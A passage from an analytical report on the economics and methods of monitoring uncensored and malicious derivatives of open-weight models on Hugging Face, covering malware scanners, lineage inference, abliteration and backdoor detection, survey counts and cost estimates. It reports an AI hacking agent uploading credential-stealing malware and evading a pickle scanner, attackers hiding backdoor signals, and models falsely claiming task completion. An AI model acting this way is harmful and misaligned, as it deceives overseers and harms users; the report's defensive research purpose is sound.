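The free results also protect students, hobbyists and small companies that will never buy anything from JFrog or Cisco. Commercial money can evidently support work that helps people who don't pay for it, as long as that work also supports a product that others will buy. A company that tracked dangerous behavior in derivative models could also publish its findings for free, but it would need a related product that businesses wanted for themselves.

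### Discoveries as marketing

Scanning companies also publish details of the malware they find. JFrog says in its annual report that sharing knowledge with developers and security teams helps to "engender trust that fuels increased usage of our products". In its blog post about the Hugging Face partnership, for example, JFrog explains several threats that other scanners had misjudged, then invites readers to sign up for a free trial of Catalog.

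Press coverage can bring a discovery to far more people. When HiddenLayer exposed the fake OpenAI release in May 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported that the repository had topped Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. It also reported that the figures were probably inflated to make the repository look popular, so there may have been far fewer victims. The story still presented HiddenLayer to a large audience as the company that had found the malware.

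The press can repeat marketing claims long after companies make them. In May 2026, The Next Web (2026) repeated JFrog's 96% figure for false alarms in an article about malicious models, more than a year after JFrog announced it.

Some of JFrog's discoveries also led to new products. In the 2025 press release, Asaf Karas, chief technology officer of JFrog's security division, says the company assigned more of its experts to scanning the hub because it had found malicious models there in early 2024. The free scans followed a year later, and JFrog released AI Catalog in the third quarter of 2025.

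JFrog's most recent discovery was malware written by an AI agent, which the company described in *The Agent That Robbed Itself* (24 November 2026). ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes the post. A new account had uploaded a repository that looked like a version of Meta's Llama but contained a program that stole passwords and access keys from the computer that loaded it and posted them to another repository on Hugging Face.

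JFrog concluded that the uploader was ARTEX, an AI hacking agent that was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the malware on its own machine. The malware worked and published the agent's secrets, including an OpenAI access key, a database password and a list of its tasks. These showed that the agent was also running a phishing server, used to trick people into giving away their passwords. JFrog could not identify the person directing the agent.

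Five hours later the same account, under a new name, uploaded a second model with no weights. Its malicious code was in ordinary Python files, which a pickle scanner does not examine, and the hub showed no warning for the model. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that anyone other than the agent had lost data.

JFrog gave away much of what it learned, including two detection rules that anyone can use to search stored models for this malware. ThreatRoundup recommends keeping PyTorch up to date, reading a model's Python files before running them, and blocking uploads to Hugging Face from servers that load models. A company can do all of this without buying anything from JFrog.

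JFrog, in turn, got publicity for its researchers. The second model also gives businesses a reason to want more than the free warnings, although it is an awkward example for JFrog because the company's own scanner is one of those on the hub. Companies gain more from publicizing strange or alarming cases than typical ones, so stories like this are a poor guide to how much harm malicious models do.

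## What it takes to track dangerous behavior across model derivatives

A behavioral monitoring service would have to find, run and prompt each new derivative, work out which model it came from, set aside copies, and judge how dangerous the answers really are. Researchers have tried nearly all of these steps, but mostly one at a time and on a small scale.

### Finding the derivatives

People who upload uncensored models usually advertise them as such, so researchers search by keyword. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything 15 prolific producers had published. This turned up 17,727 candidates. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted them into original uncensored models, compressed copies, merges, harmful datasets and false positives, and rejected about 30%. 10a Labs did not check the sorting against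 human judgment, so the error rate is unknown.

Keyword searches also return models that may be harmless. The search terms in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) included "roleplay", and a roleplay model may still refuse harmful requests. The bigger problem is that these searches miss dangerous models with bland names and descriptions. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li et al., 2025) calls large-scale discovery the biggest barrier to studying uncensored models. No search of public hubs can find a model that a criminal group has altered and kept private.

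### Inferring a model's ancestry

A monitor needs to know a derivative's parent because the parent's abilities give a first idea of what the derivative can do, and because some tests compare the two. Hugging Face lets uploaders name the parent but does not require it or check the answer. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a measurement in which more than 60% of models on the hub had no parent listed.

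The tool modelDNA infers a model's parent from its weights. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a derivative still closely resembles its parent, while models trained separately do not resemble each other. The tool samples the weights at fixed positions and compares them with stored samples from 37 well-known base models. For a model with 7 billion weights, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full 15 gigabytes and takes about two minutes. In a test on 13 models, it picked the right parent every time, and none of 107 wrong pairings passed its threshold. The test was small and covered only models whose publishers had been open about their origins.

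Casper and colleagues warn that mapping a whole model hub with current methods would take millions of comparisons between pairs of models, while potentially thousands of new models arrive each day. modelDNA needs far fewer comparisons because it checks each model against only 37 base models. But it may identify a distant ancestor and miss the immediate parent. Two uncensored models, one made from the other, could both show up only as descendants of Llama.

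Merges are another obstacle on Casper and colleagues' list, and modelDNA partly overcomes it. Most merging methods take something close to a weighted average of the parents' weights. A sample from the merged model is then the same weighted average of the parents' samples, so the tool can solve for each parent's share. For Monarch-7B, whose maker had published shares of 36%, 34% and 30%, modelDNA estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. However, someone must first supply a list of possible parents. Even with the right list, the evidence for Monarch-7B was too weak for the tool to label it a merge.

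Comparing weights cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers, because the new model's weights need not resemble the old one's. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) traces lineage without using weights, although it studies fine-tuning, not distillation. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probabilities to the examples it was trained on, and later descendants tend to inherit the increase. The pattern of increases therefore indicates which model came first. The method found the right parent 74% of the time in family trees of seven or nine models, compared with at most 17% for guessing. But it used the actual training examples, and the trees contained no merges. Someone monitoring strangers' uploads would rarely have both conditions.

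### Grouping copies and choosing what to test

10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each original uncensored model. Testing only one model from each group of original and copies would therefore avoid about 70% of the work. Compression changes the file, so a hash cannot match a compressed copy to its original, but modelDNA often can. On a scale where 1 means identical, a compressed copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

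Heavy compression makes the match less certain. When a file stores each weight in four bits or fewer, the rounding changes the weights about as much as light fine-tuning does, so the tool may not be able to tell a compressed copy of the original from a compressed copy of a slightly altered version. Casper and colleagues also list compression among the changes that can weaken a model's safety training, so a monitor would have to test some of the copies even if the match were certain.

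A monitor with a limited budget could start with the most popular models, since a few accounts receive most of the downloads. But download counts do not show who is using a model or for what, as Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) also points out. A model with few downloads could still be used by a fraud ring, which needs to download it only once.

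Descriptions can also help narrow down which derivatives to examine. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) started from about 2,700 derivatives of four small models. A keyword filter left about 1,300, and a language model scored each description on whether it documented the model's task, training method, data and safety. The researchers then read the top-scoring descriptions and typically chose three or four derivatives of each parent. This suited a study that needed well-documented models, but a monitor would also need to cover the badly documented ones.

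### Comparing weights with the parent's

Some methods check for signs of tampering before anyone reads a model's answers. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) combines two measurements to detect whether someone has removed a model's refusals.

One measurement compares the internal activity that harmful and harmless prompts produce. In a model that refuses, the two differ along a characteristic direction. Hurtado divides the size of this difference in the derivative by its size in the parent. The ratio is close to 1 if the refusals are intact and falls toward 0 as they disappear. The other measurement subtracts the derivative's weights from the parent's and calculates how much of the change lies along a single direction. A high share suggests the kind of narrow edit that commonly removes refusals, but some harmless edits look similar.

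The combined score caught 53 of 57 uncensored models and wrongly flagged about 14% of 37 harmless derivatives. On model families Hurtado left out when setting the threshold, it caught 90% of uncensored models and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones. That false-alarm rate makes the method better for deciding which models to test than for accusing anyone. It also requires the genuine parent model, and a skilled owner can train a model to pass. A model that passes probably still refuses harmful requests, but it may not be harmless, because Hurtado's labels record only refusal.

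Similar comparisons can help with learned backdoors. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) find the main directions in which fine-tuning changed a model, then watch for unusual activity along them while the model runs. In nine setups, the method flagged 93% to 100% of the answers where a trigger was present, with false alarms below 1%. This would protect a deployer whose model is already in use, but a monitor testing the model beforehand would get no alarm unless one of its prompts happened to contain the trigger.

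*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that often recovers part of the trigger phrase from the weights without running the model. But an attacker who knows the method can hide the signal during training without weakening the backdoor.

### Running the prompts and grading the answers

To question a derivative, a tester has to download it, load it with compatible software and put each prompt in the format the model requires. Sokhansanj found 8,608 repositories but tested only 20 modified models, with 50 prompts each, because testing them all "was not computationally feasible". He ran the models on a single rented machine.

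Test results depend heavily on how the prompts are worded. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested Google's Gemma-4-31B on 647 harmful requests, each worded three ways, from indirect to blunt, with eight attempts per version. The model answered 52.6% of the indirect versions at least once, but only 1.9% of the blunt ones. It refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer form, and two automated graders agreed that 86% of these requests had still received a harmful answer. Wording should matter less for a thoroughly uncensored model, which answers blunt requests too. It matters most for derivatives that have lost only some of their refusals.

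A monitor would produce too many answers for people to read, so another language model has to grade them. Sokhansanj compared five graders with his own labels on 300 answers. On the simple question of whether a model had complied, the weakest grader agreed with him 68.3% of the time and the best, GPT-5, agreed 99.7% of the time.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. Four specialized graders did little better than chance at matching human judgments of 6,642 answers. Many of the prompts were attacks meant to get past a model's refusals, which can produce strange answers, but the graders also struggled with plain requests. The sample was unusually hard because it included only answers that another automated grader had already marked as harmful. The graders were also older and mostly smaller than GPT-5. Automated grading can evidently work well on direct requests to uncensored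 models, but each new grader and set of prompts needs to be checked against human judgment.

Checking a model for dangerous behavior takes time. In a safety evaluation of mental-health conversations, *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) reports roughly 125,000 calls to language models and 218 hours of human work, which was the largest cost.

### Compliance and capability

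All these tests measure whether a model is willing to help, not whether its help is any good. The labelers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* could mark an answer as harmful even if its malicious code would not run. This is reasonable for measuring refusals, but it means a useless model can get the worst possible score.

Some ways of removing refusals make it even harder to distinguish a model's willingness to comply from its ability to do so. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) studied models trained by reinforcement learning to comply with harmful requests. The models responded as if they were complying whether or not they could do what the user asked, and one reported completing a task that required tools it did not have. A monitor that counted refusals would rate such a model as extremely dangerous.

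A test of capability has to check whether the model's help works. For hacking, software can do much of this, because an exploit either gets into the test system or fails. Anthropic's browser test of GLM-5.3, for example, counted successful exploits. Biology has no such quick check. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 57 novices to work on computer-based tasks with a model's help. Ten, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, did written and multiple-choice tasks over two months. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds, did the programming.

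Testing how much a model helps with laboratory work is even harder. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned novices to use either language models or only the internet as they attempted five laboratory tasks. The trial ran for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory equipped for moderately hazardous microbes. Experts in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the design and on whether the results were safe to publish.

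A monitor could save money by testing capability mainly on the parent models. Removing refusals does not normally teach a model anything new, so an uncensored version of a weak model should still be weak. This approach fails when someone has also trained the derivative on new material, such as examples of malware. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, although the attacker also needs suitable training data.

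### Reporting and repeating

A public ranking of the most capable uncensored models would help criminals as well as defenders, so a monitor might share its detailed results only with hubs, developers and governments. The monitor would also have to be careful about accusing uploaders. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake their tool can make, so it does not name a parent model when the evidence is inconclusive.

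The results also go out of date. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a standard safety document for open-weight models, with a notice that the document's findings cover one specific release. Anyone who fine-tunes or merges the model would have to evaluate it again, and a monitor would have to test each new version too.

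### A month of testing

10a Labs counted about 338 new original uncensored models a month between November 2025 and early March 2026. If a monitor tested each one for compliance by giving it 500 prompts, it would collect 169,000 answers a month. If the average answer were 500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), those answers would total 84.5 million tokens.

Most language models run on graphics processors, or GPUs. Renting an Nvidia H100, a common GPU for AI, costs about $2 to $12 an hour, according to Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026). *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human researchers, values GPU time at $2.50 an hour and its human experts at $119 an hour. The hourly price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

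The estimate below assumes that one GPU produces 1,000 tokens a second, which is slow for a small model, and that each model takes half an hour to download and set up. The price of automated grading comes from *MAS-Guard* (2026), a study of safety filters for AI agents. Its main experiments processed about 4.07 billion tokens for $14,000, including the graders, or $3.44 per million tokens.

| Expense | Assumptions | Cost per month |
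|---|---|---|
| GPU time | 169 hours of setup and 23.5 hours of answering, at $2.50 to $12 an hour | $480–$2,310 |
| Automated grading | 1,000 tokens per answer, at $3.44 per million | $580 |
| Human checks | 1% of answers, two minutes each, at $119 an hour | $6,700 |
| One engineer | 160 hours at $119 an hour | $19,000 |
| Total | | $26,800–$28,600 |

This comes to roughly $320,000 to $345,000 a year, or about $80 per model. GPU time and automated grading make up 4% to 10% of the total, and staff account for the rest. Testing all the compressed copies as well would multiply the computing bill by 3.4, but staff would still cost more.

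The true cost would probably be higher. Large models need several GPUs, the salary figures exclude office costs and benefits, and someone has to build the system first. *MAS-Guard* puts its total computing bill at about $80,000 including development, nearly six times the cost of the main experiments. The estimate also covers only models found by a keyword search for uncensored models. At the same computing cost per model, testing all 3.3 million models on Hugging Face once would cost $10 million or more, although many are not language models and would not need these tests.

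Deeper tests of capability would cost far more per model. If two specialists spent four weeks on each of three models, their time would cost about $114,000, or $38,000 per model. A laboratory trial would cost even more. Paying 100 participants an assumed $30 an hour to attend 39 four-hour sessions would cost $468,000, before the cost of the laboratory and its supervisors.

A year of compliance testing would cost less than 1% of the roughly $37 million that JFrog earned from Security Core in 2025, so computing cost alone cannot explain why no company offers this kind of monitoring. Cost is a more serious obstacle for academics. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025), a study of how fine-tuning affects safety, describes the price of renting commercial GPUs for a much larger version of the study as prohibitive. Sokhansanj had only one machine, which would have needed about six months to test all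 8,608 repositories at half an hour of setup per model. A large security company could rent the same GPU time for around $11,000, at $2.50 an hour.

### Why a behavioral verdict is harder to sell

The same test result could lead to opposite decisions. If a monitor reports that a derivative answered 480 of 500 harmful requests, a bank would avoid it for its customer service chatbot, but the bank's security team might want it for testing the bank's own defenses.

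The number of answers counted as harmful is also open to dispute. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used a five-point scale and counted answers at level three or above as harmful. Level three includes incomplete instructions full of caveats, and raising the threshold to level four would make the same model look safer. The choice of prompts is just as debatable. Some of Sokhansanj's prompts concern European or Chinese regulations, and an answer that breaks the rules in one country may be legal in another. Even if everyone accepted the same test, they would still have to agree on how many harmful answers make a model dangerous.

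An uploader who disliked the result could repeat the test with blunter wording and might get a much better score. There is no flagged code to show which score is right, and both may be correct because they measure responses to different prompts.

A malware scanner can usually recheck an altered file in seconds, but a behavioral monitor would have to repeat hundreds of prompts to learn whether a small change to the weights had affected the model's behavior. Behavior can also change when the weights do not, since a user can give the model new instructions, let it reason for longer or connect it to a search engine.

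A company could avoid many of these disputes by selling measurements without a verdict. For example, it could report that a given model file answered 96% of a published list of requests on a given date. Other testers could check the claim, but each customer would still have to decide whether the result justified blocking the model.

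## Who has studied dangerous derivatives, what they found and who paid

Researchers have counted thousands of derivatives that could help someone do harm, but have tested only about a hundred of them with prompts. Most of the published numbers come from four surveys. *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* and *Uncensored Open-weight Models* cover uncensored language models. The fourth, *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), covers image models that imitate real people.

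| Survey | Data up to | Models or repositories counted | Models prompted | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues | December 2024 | 34,439 | None | Researchers at Oxford University |
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | July 2025 | 11,598 | 106, including 22 censored models | Mostly researchers at US universities |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | September 2025 | 8,608 | 25, including 5 unmodified models | One academic |
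| *Uncensored Open-weight Models* | March 2026 | 12,360 | None | 10a Labs, a private company |

Each of the four studies covers a single point in time. Sokhansanj published the code for his survey, so anyone could repeat the count, but they would have to test the newer models separately.

### What 10a Labs found

The 10a Labs survey is the most recent and has the most detail about who makes uncensored models. The company found 12,360 relevant repositories published on Hugging Face since January 2024. These were 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed redistributions, 547 merges and 178 malicious datasets. Several repositories can hold the same weights, so the number of distinct models is smaller.

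People published about 89 original uncensored models a month before November 2025, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. 10a Labs attributes the increase to Heretic, Weidmann's tool for removing refusals. Removing them used to require some knowledge of a model's internal workings, but with Heretic it takes a single typed command. None of the models from October 2025 were made with Heretic, but 132 of those from November were, more than half of that month's total.

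Heretic probably explains only part of the increase. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, but roughly 155 a month were made in other ways, still well above the old rate. Some of the increase could also come from the search method, because models tagged "heretic" are easy to find by keyword.

Of at least 1,055 accounts that published an original uncensored model, 61% published just one. Redistribution is far more concentrated, as three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. The largest, mradermacher, made 36% of all compressed copies and takes requests from the public. Six months earlier, Sokhansanj also found that mradermacher ranked first, with 18.5% of the repositories in his survey and 21.5% of the downloads. The two surveys used different search terms and rules, so their agreement on the largest account is more convincing than either survey's total.

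This concentration would let a monitor see much of the supply by watching a few accounts, though it would help less with removal. The second-largest redistributor's models have disappeared from the hub since 10a Labs collected its data, but other people's copies remain.

10a Labs also searched GitHub, where programmers share source code, for applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. It found 1,643 and classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their developers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. One was an "Advanced Malware Generator". The company classed the rest as ambiguous.

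The "ambiguous" category is broad. About one application in six processes documents, and its developers may have chosen an uncensored model for convenience. Ollama, a popular program for running models on a home computer, includes the uncensored Dolphin family in its standard library, and 30% of the applications use Dolphin. Few of the applications seem to be popular, since together they had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's version of likes, or an average of seven each.

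Like the model counts, the 25% figure comes from an AI classification that nobody checked against human judgment, so the true share of malicious applications could be noticeably higher or lower.

### Who paid 10a Labs

10a Labs names no client or sponsor for the survey. *10a Labs*, a profile on the jobs site Built In, lists 28 employees and describes the customers as "AI unicorns, Fortune 10 companies, and U.S. tech leaders". (A unicorn is a startup worth more than $1 billion.) A profile with the same title on Startup Jobs, another jobs site, adds frontier AI labs to the list and says they receive adversarial testing, model evaluations and "intelligence collection". Neither profile names a customer.

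The company may have paid for the survey itself as advertising, much as JFrog publishes the malware it finds. The survey could also be a by-product of paid work. The developer of an open-weight model might well pay to learn what others have made from it, and "intelligence collection" is a plausible name for that service. If so, someone is already buying a form of derivative tracking and keeping the results private. But no public contract shows this, and the survey counts models without testing their behavior.

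10a Labs sells AI security, so it benefits if readers think the problem is serious, regardless of who paid for its count. That is a reason to want a second count from a group with no financial interest in the result.

### Two academic counts

Sokhansanj, an engineer at Drexel University who also runs a law practice, reports that his study "received no external funding". His best-known result is that uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, compared with 18.8% for unmodified models.

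The first figure is an average over the 20 modified models Sokhansanj tested. He picked them to represent different families, favoring large, recent models that would still run on expensive home computers. Individual models complied with between 35% and 96% of the requests. An unmodified DeepSeek model complied with 41%, more than the least compliant "uncensored" model. A monitor that only counted labels on the hub would therefore be wrong about how some models behave.

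The uncensored repositories in the survey had at least 43.1 million downloads in total, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for one ordinary Qwen model. Five accounts received 60.6% of the uncensored downloads. The paper's abstract gives the five accounts as "the top 5% of providers", apparently by mistake. 10a Labs then repeated the 5% and referred to models instead of downloads. With so few studies, an error like this can easily become the standard figure.

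Lin and colleagues tried to find uncensored models that are not described as such. They collected 17,104 language models and recorded which models and datasets each had come from. They labeled 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as censored, based mainly on their descriptions, then trained a neural network to classify the rest using their descriptions and origins. For example, one model's page had no information about safeguards but listed a training dataset full of harmful content, which indicated that the model was uncensored.

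The network classified 98.9% of the labeled models correctly, compared with 74.2% for a keyword search. But the labels came largely from the models' descriptions, which the network also takes as input, so the score mostly measures how well the network recovers what uploaders say.

The researchers tested 84 supposedly uncensored models with 55 harmful prompts each. On average, these models answered 69.3% of the prompts, compared with 23.1% for 22 censored models. The average refusal rate of about 30% suggests that some models labeled "uncensored" still have partial safeguards.

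The total of 11,598 also includes models that nobody had uncensored. Mistral-7B, an early model from the French company Mistral AI, is counted because the company released it without moderation. Three of Mistral AI's releases account for about 24% of all downloads in the survey. An estimate of how many people seek out models with their safeguards removed would exclude these releases.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* goes further than the other surveys in tracing how people use the models. Lin and colleagues found 52 websites and 229 GitHub applications running on uncensored models, and 32 relevant listings on three underground forums. In some of the forum posts, experienced users taught newcomers to build cheap substitutes for WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals. Much of the other use was erotic role-play, which the researchers treat as cybercrime. Some of it involves children, but some may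 be lawful entertainment for adults.

The authors mostly work at universities, which presumably paid for at least part of their time.

### Why the totals disagree

The three surveys of language models found 8,608, 11,598 and 12,360 repositories. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated" (edited to remove refusals), "uncensored" or "heretic".

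We can't tell from these numbers whether the supply is growing, because each survey counted different things. Stokel-Walker's figure depends on tags, which many uploaders leave out. Lin and colleagues counted from 2022 and included ordinary models without safeguards, whereas 10a Labs counted from 2024 and included datasets. Sokhansanj also counted roleplay models.

Changes within one survey are more informative, but they too can mislead. Sokhansanj saw growth slow in 2025 and suggested that developers were releasing fewer new models for people to modify. Two months after his data ended, production of originals rose sharply in 10a Labs' data. Anyone relying on a single survey would have missed either the slowdown or the surge, which is a practical reason to repeat the same count every month.

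### Models that imitate real people

The harm to outsiders is easier to see with image models. Someone who wants to make many deepfakes (realistic fake images) of an identifiable person can download a derivative trained on that person's face.

Hawkins and colleagues looked mainly at Civitai, a website for sharing image models. They found 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", which together had been downloaded about 14.9 million times since November 2022. Most were LoRAs, small add-on files that adjust a larger model. Some makers said they needed only 20 pictures of the person, and one tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes.

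The researchers then read the names and descriptions of about 15,000 derivatives of two popular image model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged that more than 2,000 were for making deepfakes, and 96% of those depicted women. Nearly all were on Civitai, with 197 on Hugging Face. The targets of the "Celebrity" models included a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

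For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images. Their figures therefore measure what uploaders offered and how often people downloaded it, but not how many fake images resulted or how many of those were sexual. However, 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models also had the tag "sexy".

A later investigation did assess what the models produce. Moon (2026), in *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, reports that researchers found most models on the hub would generate non-consensual deepfakes. This presumably means most of the image models they examined, since only about 50,000 of Hugging Face's 1.2 million models were text-to-image models at the time of the Oxford study.

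The makers of deepfake models don't seem to be motivated by money, at least on Civitai. Visitors can tip them in the site's own currency, but all the "Celebrity" models together had received the equivalent of about $1,500.

### Companies that examine other people's models

Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 in September 2026 are a rare case of one developer publishing a safety study of another's open-weight model. The tests covered only that model and none of the derivatives on the hub.

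Anthropic could pay for such a study out of its own budget, and it had a motive to do so because its closed models compete with GLM-5.3 and it gains if customers decide that open-weight models are dangerous. This motive gives Anthropic more reason to test a strong rival than the thousands of small derivatives that a monitor would have to cover, though it does not make the results wrong.

Alice, a company that helps AI developers maintain their safeguards, has also published a report on dangerous open models. The company warns that any teenager can download one and get instructions for making fentanyl or a pipe bomb. Alice offers the report for download and invites journalists to ask for more information, which suggests that it published the report partly for publicity.

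George Kurtz, chief executive of CrowdStrike, a large company that protects businesses against hackers, told Stokel-Walker in November 2026 that abliterated models were "certainly problematic". Such models could help hackers attack CrowdStrike's customers, among others.

### What developers disclose

The developers of the original models have the best information about them and, in many cases, plenty of money. When Casper and colleagues went through the documents of ten model families, they looked for five kinds of safety work:

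| Safeguard | Families whose documents mention it |
|---|---|
| Filtering or choosing training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Testing what happens when someone tampers with the model | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
| Training the model to resist tampering | None |
| Releasing the model in stages | None |
| Provenance methods, which help trace a model's origin and spread | None |

Provenance matters most for monitoring. A developer could, for example, hide an identifying pattern, called a watermark, in a model's weights. A monitor could then recognize derivatives without inferring their ancestry. But fine-tuning, merging or compression can make current watermarks undetectable, which may be one reason developers do not use them.

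Casper and colleagues also checked six image and video models that people commonly use for deepfakes. Two of the developers mention filtering training data for safety, and none mentions any of the other four safeguards.

The researchers collected the information in October 2025, so it misses later disclosures, and developers may have done work that their documents don't mention. But developers usually advertise their safety work, so if several were tracking derivatives of their models, at least one would probably have said so.

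Casper and colleagues say that private developers currently have limited incentives to build strong safeguards for open-weight models. They add that any safeguard can withstand only so much tampering, which makes the research a risky investment. Some developers also use legal terms or technical obstacles that make well-meant safety testing by outsiders harder. An independent monitor might therefore need funding for legal help as well as computing.

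### What governments test

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute are government bodies that test AI models, but neither appears to publish regular tests of models that other people have made from open-weight ones. In 2025 the US center published an evaluation of several open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but these were DeepSeek's own releases.

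British public money supports research on the problem. The paper by Casper and colleagues lists four authors from the UK institute, which has also published an overview of ways to manage the risks of open-weight models. The institute provided staff for a review by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) in *International AI Safety Report*, and an expert panel from 30 countries advised on it. The review says that people have adapted many open-weight models specifically for harmful tasks, and that altered image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It calls monitoring such misuse an ongoing challenge.

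The review summarizes other people's research and does not test models. Its section on open-weight models relies heavily on work by academics, who have to find their own funding. A government that wanted to know how derivatives behave would have to pay someone to study them.

An institute with a small staff can reasonably concentrate on the major releases from which derivatives are made. The institutes may also test derivatives in secret, particularly to see whether they help users with weapons or hacking, because publishing those results could be dangerous.

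### Which work has money

The field has some funding. Developers pay for tests of their own models, and Holmes reports in *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all hired the startup Irregular to test theirs. Universities and the UK government support people who study derivatives, and security companies publish occasional surveys that also serve as advertising.

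Uncensored models also attract money. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned one from the creator of Dolphin, according to *Uncensored Open-weight Models*. Other people have since uploaded 73 repackaged versions of it to Hugging Face. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* describes Muah.AI, a service that runs on uncensored models and reportedly has more than 14,000 active users, many of whom pay $19.99 a month. If half of 14,000 users paid, Muah.AI would take in about $1.7 million a year, roughly five times the estimated cost of a year's compliance testing. Its users are paying for something they want, whereas most of the people a monitor would protect don't know they are at risk.

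Some studies count models and others test a few of them, but no public source of money appears to support prompting new derivatives every month and reporting how they behave. The largest published test covered 84 supposedly uncensored models and was done once. By early 2026, people were publishing about four times that many new originals every month, according to 10a Labs' count.

The lack of public evidence of regular testing is weaker evidence of its absence than it would be for malware scanning. Scanning companies announce their work to attract customers, so an unknown scanning business would be surprising. A developer that paid to track derivatives of its own model would have good reasons not to publish the results, which might link its product to crimes and lead people to ask why it hadn't acted sooner. A government might classify its results. Some regular testing of derivatives could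 therefore exist without any public record.

Private testing would still be of little use to most outsiders. If a developer keeps its results to itself, a hospital cannot use them to learn whether a new derivative makes attacks on its network more likely, and they are no help to a woman whose face someone has used to train an image model.

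## Who is harmed, who can prevent it and who will pay

Many companies could afford regular compliance testing of new uncensored models. The proposed explanation for why no company sells such a service has four premises:

1. People pay for a safety check according to how much harm it prevents to themselves.
2. Malware in a model mostly harms whoever downloads it.
3. A model that helps with crime or abuse mostly harms people who never downloaded it.
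4. Those people will not pool their money to buy protection, and nobody else has enough reason to buy it for them.

If all four are true, scanning will find buyers and monitoring will not, even if monitoring would prevent more harm than it costs.

Economists applied similar reasoning to computer security long before anyone shared language models. In their 2006 review of this work, *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore observed that systems are especially likely to fail when the people guarding them are not the ones who suffer from a failure.

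### What a check is worth

A safety check lowers the chance of some harm. Its value to a buyer is:

*fall in the chance of harm × the buyer's own loss*

Its value to society also includes what the harm would cost other people:

*fall in the chance of harm × (the buyer's own loss + everyone else's loss)*

A buyer who considers only their own finances will pay up to the first amount. The difference between the two amounts is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction. Air pollution is an example. Anderson and Moore compare insecure computers to it because the people who connect them to the internet do not bear all the consequences.

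The economist Varian models this more generally in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. Two people can each put effort into keeping a system working, and the probability P that it works depends on both efforts. Person 1 gains v₁ if it works and pays c₁ for each unit of effort, x₁, so their payoff is P × v₁ − c₁x₁. With v₂, c₂ and x₂ defined the same way for person 2, their combined payoff is P × (v₁ + v₂) − c₁x₁ − c₂x₂. Person 1 stops when another dollar of effort would bring them less than a dollar of benefit, even if it would bring the two of them together much more.

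The adoption of internet security protocols supports the premise that people pay mainly to protect themselves. By 2010, many organizations had adopted SSH and IPsec, which secure connections between computers, but few had adopted DNSSEC, which secures the system for looking up internet addresses. In *The Economics of Cybersecurity*, Moore attributes this difference to the fact that SSH made a firm safer straight away, whereas DNSSEC did little for a firm until many others had adopted it too.

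In Anderson and Moore's banking example, American banks generally had to refund customers who disputed a card payment, while British banks could usually insist that the customer was mistaken. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud, apparently because staff who could dismiss complaints became careless. Having to cover losses seems to have made American banks more careful without making them spend more, so a company's security budget is a poor measure of how well it handles a risk.

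If monitoring barely lowered the chance of harm, it would be worth little to anyone, which would explain the lack of funding even without externalities. Stokel-Walker notes that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that this is different from making such models available to everyone. Monitoring that led a hub to remove the most dangerous derivatives would therefore mainly stop people with little skill or patience. It may stop fewer of them now that Heretic can remove a model's refusals with one command.

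### An invented example

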